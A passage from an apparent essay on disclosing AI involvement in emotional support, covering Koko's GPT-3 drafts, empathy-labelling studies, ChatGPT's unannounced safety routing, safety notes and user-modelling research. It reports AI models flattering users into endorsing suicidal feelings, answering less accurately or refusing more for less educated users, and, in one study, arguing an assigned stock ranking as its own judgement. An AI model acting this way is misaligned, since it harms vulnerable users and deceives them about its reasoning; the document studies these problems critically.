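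The ethical defence is less convincing. Morris called the feature "opt-in", but only the volunteers opted in, by asking for a draft. Recipients could only choose whether to open a reply they had asked for while upset. Consent given on joining is a weak justification for this. Facebook made a similar argument after revealing in 2014 that it had experimented on the emotions of 689,000 users. It said people should have known from its terms of service that such experiments were possible. Anonymity protects privacy, but it doesn't help someone hurt by a thoughtless message. A decision not to publish makes outside checking harder, so it is a weak reason to require less of it.

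A person approved every Koko message, a safeguard that most chatbots lack. But that person was an untrained volunteer, possibly also in difficulty, who could accept a fluent draft in a few seconds. The care-home rules on hidden medicine involve a pharmacist and someone to speak for the patient, and nobody outside Koko seems to have played either role. Alex John London, who directs an ethics centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that organisations should seek outside review even when the law does not require it. He also wanted to know how Koko had kept people in acute crisis out of the test. Morris later said that Koko was looking for a way to have a third-party board review changes to its product.

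### The same words under two labels

A better test of how much disclosure lowers a message's ratings keeps the words the same and changes only the stated author. Koko had run such a test in January 2018. It gave 1,284 new users replies written by other users, but told about a third of them that the reply came from the bot, which introduced it with "I'm just a robot and I'm still learning, but here's a thought". Koko was attributing human writing to a machine, the reverse of what its critics later suspected. Morris and colleagues admit that the bot's modesty may have affected the ratings, and they could not check whether users believed the reply came from the bot.

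The best-known early experiment with a modern language model is *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024). Participants received a message from a person or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. They felt more heard when an AI had written the message, but less heard when they believed an AI had written it. According to a summary in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so accurately labelled AI messages made participants feel about as heard as accurately labelled human ones.

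Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, all of whom got replies from an AI. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply that they thought either an AI or another participant was writing. Those who thought it came from another participant rated it more empathic, by about a third of a standard deviation. Across the studies, people who thought a human had replied also reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones. Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the first study with a newer model and 272 people, and found a somewhat larger gap of nearly half a standard deviation.

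Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, measured closeness rather than empathy. Students in Germany spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner of the same gender, whose answers had been prepared weeks or months earlier. Some of these answers came from real students, and others from characters that an AI model had invented. The researchers told some participants that their partner was a person and others that it was an AI, which was false for about half of each group.

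| Experiment | Who wrote the words | Measure | Labelled as a person's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Koko users | Share rated "good" | 60.6% | 51.6% |
| Zhao | An AI | Empathy, out of 10 | 9.15 | 8.46 |
| Kleinert and colleagues | Students or an AI | Closeness, on a nine-step scale | 4.17 | 3.72 |

The AI label lowered the score each time, but most of the score remained. Zhao's participants rated what they believed was a machine above 8 out of 10 for empathy. In the German study, people who thought they were talking to an AI still felt closer to it at the end than at the beginning.

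Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people and then another 500 to rate relationship advice, and found only limited evidence that the AI label did any harm. The wording mattered much more. Their participants seem to have been judging the advice as readers, whereas Rubin's had just described something that had happened to them. People probably care more about who wrote a message when it responds to their own experience.

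Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, found that labelling emotional support as coming from an AI can benefit the recipient. In six studies, 3,341 people received support after a minor unpleasant experience, such as a rude remark, or imagined receiving it. Those who believed the support came from an AI were less afraid that the helper would think badly of them, and felt better as a result. Participants also expected little empathy from an AI and were pleasantly surprised. The studies covered only small slights and measured feelings immediately afterwards, so it is unclear whether the same would hold for someone writing to Koko about an eating disorder.

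None of these labels matches Koko's notification, which credited a person and a bot together. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* offers the closest comparison. In it, 1,050 people rated medical advice that they believed came from a human, an AI, or a human working with an AI. They found the joint advice less empathic than the human's and no more empathic than the AI's. If Koko's recipients had believed the notification, it should have lowered their ratings about as much as a plain AI label would. Yet they rated those messages higher than the ones volunteers wrote alone. GPT-3 may have written so much better than the volunteers that the label didn't matter, or many recipients may not have registered the label. Koko's ratings don't show which explanation is right, and the second would mean that the notification had not really disclosed anything.

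### Words or attention

Hiding an AI's part in a comforting message could be fairly harmless or quite serious, depending on why labelling the message lowers its ratings. Perhaps people value the words themselves, and the label distracts them by triggering a prejudice against machines. Leaving it off would then help them judge the words on their merits. But people may instead value the fact that someone has read about their trouble and taken time over it. In that case, the message comforts them partly because they believe something false, and the concealment maintains that belief.

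If the label were only a distraction, it should lower opinions of a message fairly evenly. There is some evidence of this in the medical study, where people also found the advice less reliable when they thought an AI had been involved. Wanting company wouldn't explain that result, which looks like general distrust. Such distrust could fade as people get used to AI, and Wakslak has said that the effects may change. There was no clear sign of this by the end of 2025, when Zhao found a larger gap than Rubin and colleagues had.

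More of the evidence points to attention than to prejudice. In Rubin's studies, the gap came mainly from replies that stressed sharing the person's feelings and caring about them. Zhao found a clear difference in how much participants thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them, but not in how well they thought the writer understood them. People apparently accept that a machine can understand their situation, but miss having someone who cares about it. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that Rubin's participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once. Prejudice could explain some of that waiting, but it is harder to see why it would mainly affect how much people feel cared for.

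So the comfort people lose when AI involvement is disclosed seems to depend largely on believing that someone was paying attention to them. Most of what they value in these messages remains after disclosure, and some of it may not depend on the reply at all. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* also mentions research in which talking about their feelings for 25 minutes helped people whether they believed the listener was a person or an AI. People also react differently to automated empathy. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant found "the whole mimicking empathy" annoying, while another knew that a message was automated and still thought it "kind".

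A single message can contain both "It's hard to make changes in our lives," which is true whoever writes it, and "I've been there," which is true only if the writer has been there. Koko had already faced this problem in 2016, when its bot answered new posts by reusing other users' old replies. Morris and colleagues concluded that some of those replies, such as one about having struggled with an eating disorder, were inappropriate for a bot to send. A volunteer who sends GPT-3's "I've been there" without having been there tells a small lie, even if the intention is good, and adding "written in collaboration with Koko Bot" doesn't correct it.

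In the German experiment, when participants believed they were talking to a person and the questions were personal, they felt closer to the AI's characters (4.48 on the nine-step scale) than to the real students (3.85). Kleinert and colleagues attribute this to the characters' having revealed more about themselves. But the model had invented the characters and their experiences, so participants who felt close to them were wrong about who was writing and about whether any of it had happened. The researchers told participants the truth by email after the study ended, but a commercial service that relied on the same effect would have a strong incentive not to tell its users.

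Koko's recipients were probably less mistaken than that, because a volunteer had received their post, presumably read it and decided that the reply would do. A recipient who took comfort in the volunteer's attention was right to do so if the volunteer had rewritten half of the draft, but much less so if the volunteer had accepted it at a glance. The notification was the same in both cases, and Koko never reported how often volunteers changed what GPT-3 had written. Response times fell by half, which suggests that many volunteers gave each reply less thought than they would have without GPT-3. Morris reported the faster replies as an improvement, and for someone waiting alone at night they may have been one. But if people want another person's time, the faster replies gave them less of it.

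Koko could have told recipients more about how the replies were written and still helped them. "A volunteer read your post and chose this reply, which an AI drafted" is hardly longer than the notification it used. Some recipients would have liked the message less, but if Raveendhran and Foulk are right, others would have been relieved, because the people most ashamed of a problem have the most to gain from an adviser who cannot look down on them. Arcesilaus's friend, who went without necessities to hide his poverty, might have told a machine. Concealing the AI to protect people's comfort would have denied that relief to those who needed it.

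Vague labels also affect people who write their own messages. Rubin's participants felt less supported by a reply they believed to be human when they suspected, unprompted, that an AI had helped. This effect was not clear in Zhao's smaller sample. Anat Perry, who worked on the original studies, warns in British Friends of the Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI* that as people come to assume AI wrote every message, they may stop believing that any are sincere. Some of Koko's volunteers ignored the button that October and wrote their own encouragement. Unless the service clearly labels the replies a machine drafted, people who receive these volunteers' messages have less reason to believe that someone made the effort to write them.

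## ChatGPT's switch to another model for users in distress

In late September 2025, people using ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, discovered that a model they had not chosen was writing some of its replies. Many had selected GPT-4o, an older model they liked for its warmth, and the menu still showed GPT-4o. But when they wrote something emotional, a router sent that message to a different model. At first, ChatGPT showed no notice of the switch, whereas Koko's recipients had at least seen a line about a bot with each reply.

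In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, a blog post of 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a question at some length before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety rules more consistently. The company did not mention whether users would know when a switch happened.

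The router chooses a model for each message separately. Suppose a man selects GPT-4o and asks it for a soup recipe, which it gives him. He then writes that he hasn't slept since his brother's funeral and can't see the point of cooking for one. Software that checks the conversation for signs of distress flags this message, and the router sends it to the more cautious model. If he next asks how long to boil the lentils, GPT-4o answers again. He sees GPT-4o's name throughout the conversation, although the other model wrote one of the replies.

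### What users could see

On 27 September, someone reported on X that the technical data ChatGPT sends to the browser with each reply listed an undocumented model, gpt-5-chat-safety, as the source of some replies. Lex (2025), in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, examined 48 exchanges the next day and found that the switch did not require anything like acute distress. The request "Distil that last reply for me" went to the ordinary model, while "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot.

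This evidence is thin because it comes from a few dozen messages in one user's style, which Lex analysed with another language model. Lex was also testing GPT-5's automatic setting, in which the user lets ChatGPT pick the model. The messages therefore show how easily the router switched models, but not that it overrode a user's choice of model.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September that the router responded to more than acute distress. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), he said OpenAI was testing a system that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". Each switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would say which model was active "when asked". The Decoder noted that this was much broader than the original announcement, and reported that users had also found a separate route for requests that might be illegal.

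By mid-October OpenAI had added a label showing when a different model had replied. In *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, a user describes seeing "GPT-5 used" under replies while the menu still showed GPT-4o. OpenAI explained on its help page that ChatGPT sends some sensitive conversations to models that "handle these topics with extra care". The label disclosed the switch as it happened, but it was not very noticeable. One forum user reported that on a computer it appeared only when the pointer rested on a tiny icon, and that the mobile app didn't show it at all.

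Until the label arrived, the menu misled users about which model had written some replies. OpenAI could argue that its post of 2 September counted as standing disclosure, but few users read company announcements, and even those who had read the post would not have expected a switch after a friendly remark. The model name in the menu played the same role as the heading on Netflix's list of substitute films, which determined whether the list misled anyone.

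People also had trouble working out why their answers had changed. Diana (2025), in *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, complained that GPT-4o's fiction had become flat and that its replies got shorter after two or three turns. Diana scored the earlier writing 14 out of 14 and the newer writing 4, though these scores are one person's opinion. In the discussion that followed, one person blamed secret routing to GPT-5, another thought OpenAI was saving money, and a third defended the company and described how GPT-4o had encouraged delusions. Any of them could have been right about Diana's stories, and users had little information to tell which.

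### Asking ChatGPT which model answered

Turley promised that ChatGPT would name the active model on request, a rare example of such disclosure in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI repeated the promise on 3 October in its *Model Release Notes*. But the help page, as a user quoted it in Diana's thread, warned that what a reply says about its own model "can be mistaken or generic", and told users to rely on the label instead. A language model generates its own name the same way it generates other text, and it may not have access to the router's record.

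Even a correct answer could mislead, because the router chooses a model for each message separately. If a user gets an oddly stiff reply and asks "Which model are you?", that question may well go back to GPT-4o. ChatGPT can then truthfully answer "GPT-4o", and the user will conclude that GPT-4o wrote the stiff reply too. Mary misled her boyfriend in much the same way when she said that her former boyfriend had been ill for two weeks. The question can also cause a switch itself, if Lex is right that asking about the chatbot's nature does so.

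A user's own records are a better source. In *GPT-5.5 thinking silently routed to 5.4 for 8 days*, a user describes downloading their ChatGPT data in 2026 and finding both the model they had selected and the model that had answered. This case did not involve distress, but a user who suspected a safety switch and could read a data file could check for one in the same way. The model label may be wrong, however. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a forum discussion from August 2026, a user claimed that the label named the selected model when a smaller one had answered, and OpenAI replied that it was looking into the problem.

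### When no switch is needed

On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began sending distressed users' messages to GPT-5 Instant, the fast model most people were using, unless the user had selected a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress and respond to it as well as the reasoning model did. Someone already using GPT-5 Instant therefore stayed with it, and the model responded to them differently.

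This made the label less informative. "Used GPT-5" shows that the model has changed, but not whether a single model has adapted its reply to the user. That often doesn't matter, because a gentler reply with a crisis line makes it fairly obvious what ChatGPT has inferred. Friends don't announce that they are about to be gentle either. The lack of notice matters more when the model leaves something out, since the user may not realise that a fuller answer was available.

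OpenAI later gave paying users more control over most other switching. In December 2025 it stopped sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed to cost-cutting. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o. By June, users could turn off automatic switching between the fast model and the reasoning model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. In September OpenAI ended that kind of switching for Plus and Pro subscribers, but wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that ChatGPT "can still switch automatically for safety purposes".

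The note gave no way to turn this off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, the current guide to choosing a model, covers thinking levels and usage limits in detail but doesn't mention that ChatGPT switches models when a user is in distress. A subscriber who reads it carefully could still expect the model they select to answer every message until they reach a usage limit.

### Notes carried into later conversations

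Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also been able to adapt to what a user wrote in an earlier conversation. Suppose a woman writes on Monday that her family would be better off without her. On Thursday, she asks in a new conversation how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. By itself, the second message could come from a parent asking about medicine safety at home. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries to connect the two messages.

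A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier warning signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes it, and ChatGPT can use it in a later conversation to decide whether to withhold details, calm things down or suggest where to get help. OpenAI says it keeps these notes for a limited time, without saying how long, and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

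OpenAI tested the changes on conversations designed to be difficult. When the warning signs and the risky request were in the same long conversation, ChatGPT's rate of safe responses improved by 50 percent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent in cases of harm to others. When they were in separate conversations, the improvements were 39 and 52 percent, respectively. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50 percent improvement could mean going from 40 safe responses in 100 to 60, or from 60 to 90.

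The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy score is more worrying, because it could come from many notes with trivial slips or from a smaller number that are badly wrong. For example, a note might record that a user plans to kill himself when he was writing dialogue for a character who does. OpenAI also found that in everyday chats users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is some evidence that the notes don't spoil ordinary conversations, but it doesn't show whether people would accept ChatGPT keeping such notes about them.

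Users seem to have no way to see, correct or delete the notes, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention one. *Memory in ChatGPT* describes how to review and delete what ChatGPT remembers for personalisation, but OpenAI treats safety notes as separate from memory. Turning memory off doesn't stop ChatGPT from using "limited" safety information in rare, high-risk situations, nor does opening a temporary chat, which isn't saved in the user's history. *Data controls in ChatGPT* says the same about memory and describes no other setting that would. ChatGPT can list sources under a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped it. OpenAI also doesn't explain whether deleting a conversation deletes a note based on it.

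Care homes also keep records of covert help, but partly so that a pharmacist, a relative or an inspector can object. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when ChatGPT should create a safety note and how long it should take the note into account, much as a pharmacist might help write a care home's general policy. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone outside the company checking the notes about a particular person, and that person can't check them either.

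### What ChatGPT tells people it takes for teenagers

OpenAI is much more open when it guesses a user's age. In January 2026, it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account belonged to someone under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how they use ChatGPT and what age they have given. Accounts identified as belonging to teenagers get a version with less graphic violence, no romantic roleplay and less material about extreme dieting, among other restrictions. OpenAI had acknowledged in *Building towards age prediction* that even the best systems would sometimes struggle. When ChatGPT is unsure, it assumes the user is under 18, so OpenAI has chosen to misjudge more adults to miss fewer teenagers.

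According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, an adult whose account moves to the teenage version gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. Anyone can also look up their age category in the settings. In November 2025, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that some adults were annoyed to receive these emails.

OpenAI promises the email to people who previously had the adult version, but not to new users whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers from the start, who would have to think to check the settings. The email also can't show which later answers the restrictions have changed. An adult novelist who ignores it might wonder months later why ChatGPT keeps toning down a battle scene.

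An adult whose age ChatGPT has misjudged may have to give a selfie or a government identity document to Persona, an outside company, which deletes it within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that many adults minded the extra step less than having to hand over more personal details because a chatbot had misread them. In January OpenAI had promised these adults they would "always have a fast, simple way" to restore their access. By November it was warning that verification was unavailable for some accounts, and that a fault in the mobile app was showing the option to some people who couldn't use it.

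Even so, the notice lets an adult learn of the mistake and dispute it, and lets OpenAI count how many people prove it wrong. That count will be too low, because some adults won't bother to dispute the mistake or won't want to send a selfie. But OpenAI has no comparable source of corrections for its guesses about distress.

### How many of the flags are wrong

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15 percent of users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent may be unusually attached to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group.

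When a condition is this rare, even a good detector mostly flags people who don't have it. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the dangerous conversations, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

OpenAI has not published its detector's error rates, so the two rates below are invented. Take 800 million weekly users, of whom 0.15 percent, or 1.2 million, show signs of suicidal planning. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everybody else.

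- It correctly flags 90 percent of 1.2 million people, which is 1.08 million.
- It wrongly flags 1 percent of the other 798.8 million, which is about 8 million.
- It flags about 9.07 million people altogether, and 88 percent of them are not suicidal.

The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms:

| Share of other users wrongly flagged | People wrongly flagged | Share of all flags that are wrong |
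|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,988,000 | 88% |
| 0.1% | 798,800 | 43% |
| 0.01% | 79,880 | 7% |

For most of its flags to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one in 740 people who are not suicidal. This may be harder than it sounds, because the router checks individual messages and each person sends many. If its mistakes were independent and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless messages, someone who sent 50 of them in a week would have about a 40 percent chance of being flagged at least once. To wrongly flag only 1 percent of such users in a week, it could flag only about one harmless message in 5,000. In practice, the mistakes would probably cluster among people who write about dark subjects or treat the chatbot as a friend.

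The calculation may also exaggerate the problem, because it counts a flag as wrong whenever the person isn't suicidal. The man with the soup recipe may not be suicidal, but a careful reply could still help him. If we also count people with signs of psychosis, mania or strong attachment as needing the switch, and ignore the overlap between the groups, the share of wrong flags falls from 88 to about 75 percent.

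The switch can still be worthwhile even if a high share of flags are wrong. In the first example, about seven people get a needlessly cautious reply for each suicidal person who gets a more careful one. If the only harm to those seven is a slightly duller answer, the switch is worth making, and most of them would probably agree.

Leaving those seven people uninformed is much harder to justify, because they could correct the mistake more easily than anyone else. A novelist could write "This is for chapter nine", and a nurse could explain that she needs the dose for work. But they have no reason to explain if they don't know that ChatGPT has taken them to be at risk. They may rephrase the request several times or conclude that the model has got worse, as Diana did. OpenAI also loses information it could use to improve the detector. It can ask experts to review conversations, but the clinicians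 it worked with agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time on whether a reply was good.

OpenAI couldn't take every user at their word, because someone in real danger can also claim to be writing a novel. But ChatGPT could respond to a correction by dropping the soothing tone while still withholding details that might help someone hurt themselves.

### Whether to tell someone in a crisis

OpenAI's strongest argument for the switch is that users' lives are at risk. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* mentions American lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT helped a teenager kill himself, including by offering to help with his suicide note. GPT-4o in particular had a poor record. The Decoder reports that an update in the spring of 2025 made it so flattering that it endorsed users' destructive feelings, even suicidal ones, and that OpenAI withdrew the update. Clinicians later compared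 replies to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o.

This argument also explains why OpenAI might not let users decline the switch. The people most attached to GPT-4o would be the most likely to decline it, and they may also have been the people GPT-4o could harm most.

A defender of switching models silently could add that a notice might do harm. A person who has just admitted to suicidal thoughts for the first time might be frightened or ashamed to read that a computer has classified them as a risk, and might stop writing. A blunt notice could also bring back the fear of being judged, which Raveendhran and Foulk found to be weaker when people thought an AI was comforting them.

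A notice can easily be less blunt, however. OpenAI's label referred to sensitive conversations and extra care, which describes the topic without diagnosing the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* shows a "Help is available" message with the number of a crisis line. A person who sees that message can tell what ChatGPT has inferred about them. OpenAI evidently thinks that some people in a crisis can bear to know this, so the risk of shame is a reason to word a notice carefully rather than omit it.

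The users argue that OpenAI overrode a choice they were entitled to make. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, quotes one who complained of "silent overrides" and thought the menu of models had become "basically UI theater". Nield compares their position to watching television with the parental controls locked on when there are no children in the house. The switch looks paternalistic by Dworkin's definition if OpenAI made it only for the users' own good.

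OpenAI's motives may have been more mixed than that. The company had lawsuits to worry about, and some users suspected that it was moving them to GPT-5 to save money. That suspicion fits poorly with the original plan to use reasoning models, which spend longer on each answer, but better with the later decision to use a fast model. No one outside OpenAI could tell which motive had led to a particular switch.

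The users' complaint is somewhat stronger because they had paid to choose their model. A subscription didn't entitle them to GPT-4o forever, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring it in February 2026. People who disliked that decision could cancel or find another chatbot. They couldn't respond that way in September 2025, when OpenAI quietly replaced the model they had chosen from the menu. OpenAI had good reasons to send some messages to a different model, but it could have done so without the menu showing the wrong one.

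Naming the model when users ask is not enough to solve this problem. It helps only people who already suspect something, and the answer may name the wrong model or one that wrote a different message. Even an accurate answer tells them only which model is active. Someone who learns that GPT-5 wrote a reply still doesn't know that ChatGPT had flagged them as possibly suicidal, so they can't dispute that judgment.

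The label was better, and OpenAI could improve it by making it visible without hovering and on every phone. It could also tell new users, while they are well, that ChatGPT may use a more cautious model if they seem to be in distress, and let them choose whether to hear about a switch at the time or find it later in their settings. Some would prefer not to be interrupted, and ChatGPT would then have something closer to their consent for not telling them at the time. The notice would also have to cover changes within a single model, or it would miss much of what ChatGPT now does.

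The safety notes are a harder case because they also cover people who may be planning to hurt somebody else. If such a person could read and delete the notes, they could remove the warning signs before asking the next question. That is a good reason to limit deletion, and perhaps to let an outside reviewer see some notes that the user can't, but not to hide every note from the user it describes. If a note mistakes a fictional character's plans for the user's, the user could add a correction without erasing the original, and ChatGPT would have both versions the next time the subject came up.

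## How chatbots adjust answers to a guessed picture of the user

OpenAI's safety notes are short texts, so the company could show them to the people they describe. But a chatbot can also adjust its answers to a picture of the user that nobody has written down. The chatbot's makers may not know what this picture contains, and the user usually doesn't know it exists.

A chatbot's picture of its user comes from how language models are trained. The model learns to predict the next word of a passage, which is easier with some idea of who is writing. A letter that begins with a complaint about a maths teacher will probably continue differently from one that begins with a complaint about a pension. Training therefore strengthens internal patterns that track a writer's likely age, schooling or income, though no programmer asked for them. These patterns remain when a company trains the model further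 as an assistant, and they then apply to the user.

### Reading the guesses and changing them

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, found such patterns in LLaMa2Chat-13B, Meta's openly released chatbot model. They looked for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. To do this, they needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had language models invent 13,900 conversations.

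As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers holds a list of 5,120 numbers for every word or piece of a word. The researchers added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" to the end of a conversation and recorded the numbers at the last word. They then trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to recognise each category, such as "adolescent". A probe multiplies each number *x* by a weight *θ*, adds up the results, and uses a function *σ* to turn the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

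*p* = *σ*(*θ*₁*x*₁ + *θ*₂*x*₂ + … + *θ*₅₁₂₀*x*₅₁₂₀)

On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the attribute. Accuracy generally rose in the later layers, which suggests that the model was inferring the attribute, since a probe that only picked up telltale words should have done about as well in the early layers. Invented users are probably easier to classify than real ones, though, because a model told to write a poor user is likely to have that user mention money.

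A probe can detect information about the user that the model never uses. To test whether the model used it, Chen and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers toward, say, high status, then in the opposite direction, and compared the answers. They asked 30 questions per attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the settings in 93 to 100 percent of cases.

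Some of the changes went beyond tone. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. When the user's socioeconomic status was set to low, it said there were no direct flights. A user who believed this would be wrong about which flights were available because of the chatbot's guess about their income.

The researchers then put the guesses on a dashboard beside the chat. It showed the model's confidence as a percentage and had arrows that let users overrule the guesses. Nineteen people used it while asking for a party outfit, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. After six turns, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Across all turns, they were right more often for men (70.4 percent) than for women (58.6 percent).

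Some participants were surprised that a chatbot had any picture of them. Five found it uncomfortable to look at, but the group still strongly wanted to see it, averaging 6.11 on a seven-point scale. One said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by experimenting with the controls. A man who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives set his status to low and got an eight-day trip. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said that this made her sad. Participants still wanted the chatbot to consider who they were. One man would have been happy with a stereotypical answer for men, because the chatbot had mistaken him for a woman and kept suggesting dresses. The participants were mostly students and researchers with a technical background, and people less comfortable with software might not have experimented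 so freely.

The dashboard turned a change the system makes by itself into one the user controls. In *Responsible Personalisation*, a paper about robots, Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) call the first kind of change adaptation and the second customisation. Commercial assistants have since offered customisation mainly through explicit records. In June 2026, for instance, ChatGPT began letting users connect their bank accounts and save "financial memories". Users can read and delete saved memories, but even if they delete them all, the model can guess their age and schooling again from how they write their next message.

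### Who gets the worse answer

A user model can do harm because it can affect whether an answer is right, not just which examples the chatbot uses to explain it. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) describes tests in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were given a short biography of the user before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with little formal education or weak English. Claude 3 Opus also refused to answer nearly 11 percent of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6 percent when there was no biography.

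The correct answer to a science question doesn't depend on who asks it, so these users were getting worse service. The figures are from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. Advice that differs between users is harder to judge, because good advice depends on the person.

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models change their advice when a user mentions being autistic. They took 12 documented stereotypes of autistic people, such as being introverted or obsessive, and wrote a dilemma for each. In one, the user is drained after a long day and asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline. Six language models expanded each dilemma into 120 versions, then answered them with and without a sentence such as "I am autistic". The researchers also stated the stereotyped trait or its opposite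 directly, to check that the dilemmas measured what they were meant to. They collected 345,000 answers in total.

Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice for 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The advice changed most for social invitations, which Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining 74.4 percent of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5 percent when the user didn't. Across the six models, a recommendation to decline became about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also steered autistic users away from dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices, though the effect on confrontations was fairly small. The advice changed little in dilemmas about honesty, meanness or low intelligence.

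The researchers' main measure divides the difference between the two rates by the larger rate. For Claude and the invitations, this gives (74.4 − 15.5) ÷ 74.4, or 0.79. A recommendation that rises from 1 percent to 4 percent scores 0.75, though few users would notice the change. The raw percentages therefore matter more than the scores.

The models seem to have done more than treat "autistic" as a synonym for "introverted". If that were all they did, the dilemmas most affected by one word should also have been the most affected by the other. This was true for some stereotypes, but the average correlation was weak, between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. The models may be more cautious with anyone who mentions a diagnosis, but this experiment didn't test that.

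Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the results to 11 autistic adults. Some found the cautious advice affirming. A person who dreads the pub after work, for example, may be relieved to hear that staying at home is fine. Others found the advice infantilising and worried that it would keep vulnerable people from the company they needed. One complained that it "takes a statistic and smears it across everybody". Another thought one of the generalisations was blunt but "not necessarily wrong".

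These users had told the chatbot that they were autistic, but it was guessing that a particular user would be better off at home. A friend might make the same guess, but a friend has probably seen the person at a party. Either could ask "Do you want to go?" If the chatbot just says "It's fine to rest", the user gets a kind and reasonable answer and can't tell that someone else with the same question would have been told "Go for an hour". Cureton's objection to offensive help applies here, since the user cannot dispute an assumption the answer doesn't state.

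### The same argument, fitted to the listener

The autism study did not measure what people did with the advice, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) measured whether people changed their minds. The researchers recruited 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market and asked them to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. They hid the names of the companies, which were real, and gave participants market data and a case for and against investing in each. Participants' first rankings showed no obvious favourite.

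Participants then discussed their ranking with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned to it. The researchers rotated through the six possible orders, regardless of the participant, and told the model to present the assigned ranking as its own judgement. After at least five messages, participants ranked the companies again.

The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately, so a quarter of the participants got both, a quarter got neither, and a quarter got each kind alone. In the first kind, the model matched its style to the participant's personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. In the second, it fitted its arguments to the participant's circumstances, using their age, gender, ethnicity, education, job, location, income, household and values. Every reply with this second kind had to connect the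 stocks to at least one concrete fact about the participant's life.

The model's instructions kept everything else the same. It went through six steps with everyone, from stating its ranking and defending its first choice to comparing neighbouring companies and summing up. It could use only facts that participants could see, and it occasionally reminded them that the decision was theirs. When another language model checked the transcripts without knowing their group, the amount of evidence was equivalent with and without each kind of personalisation.

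| Result | General arguments | Arguments fitted to circumstances | Neutral style | Style fitted to personality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
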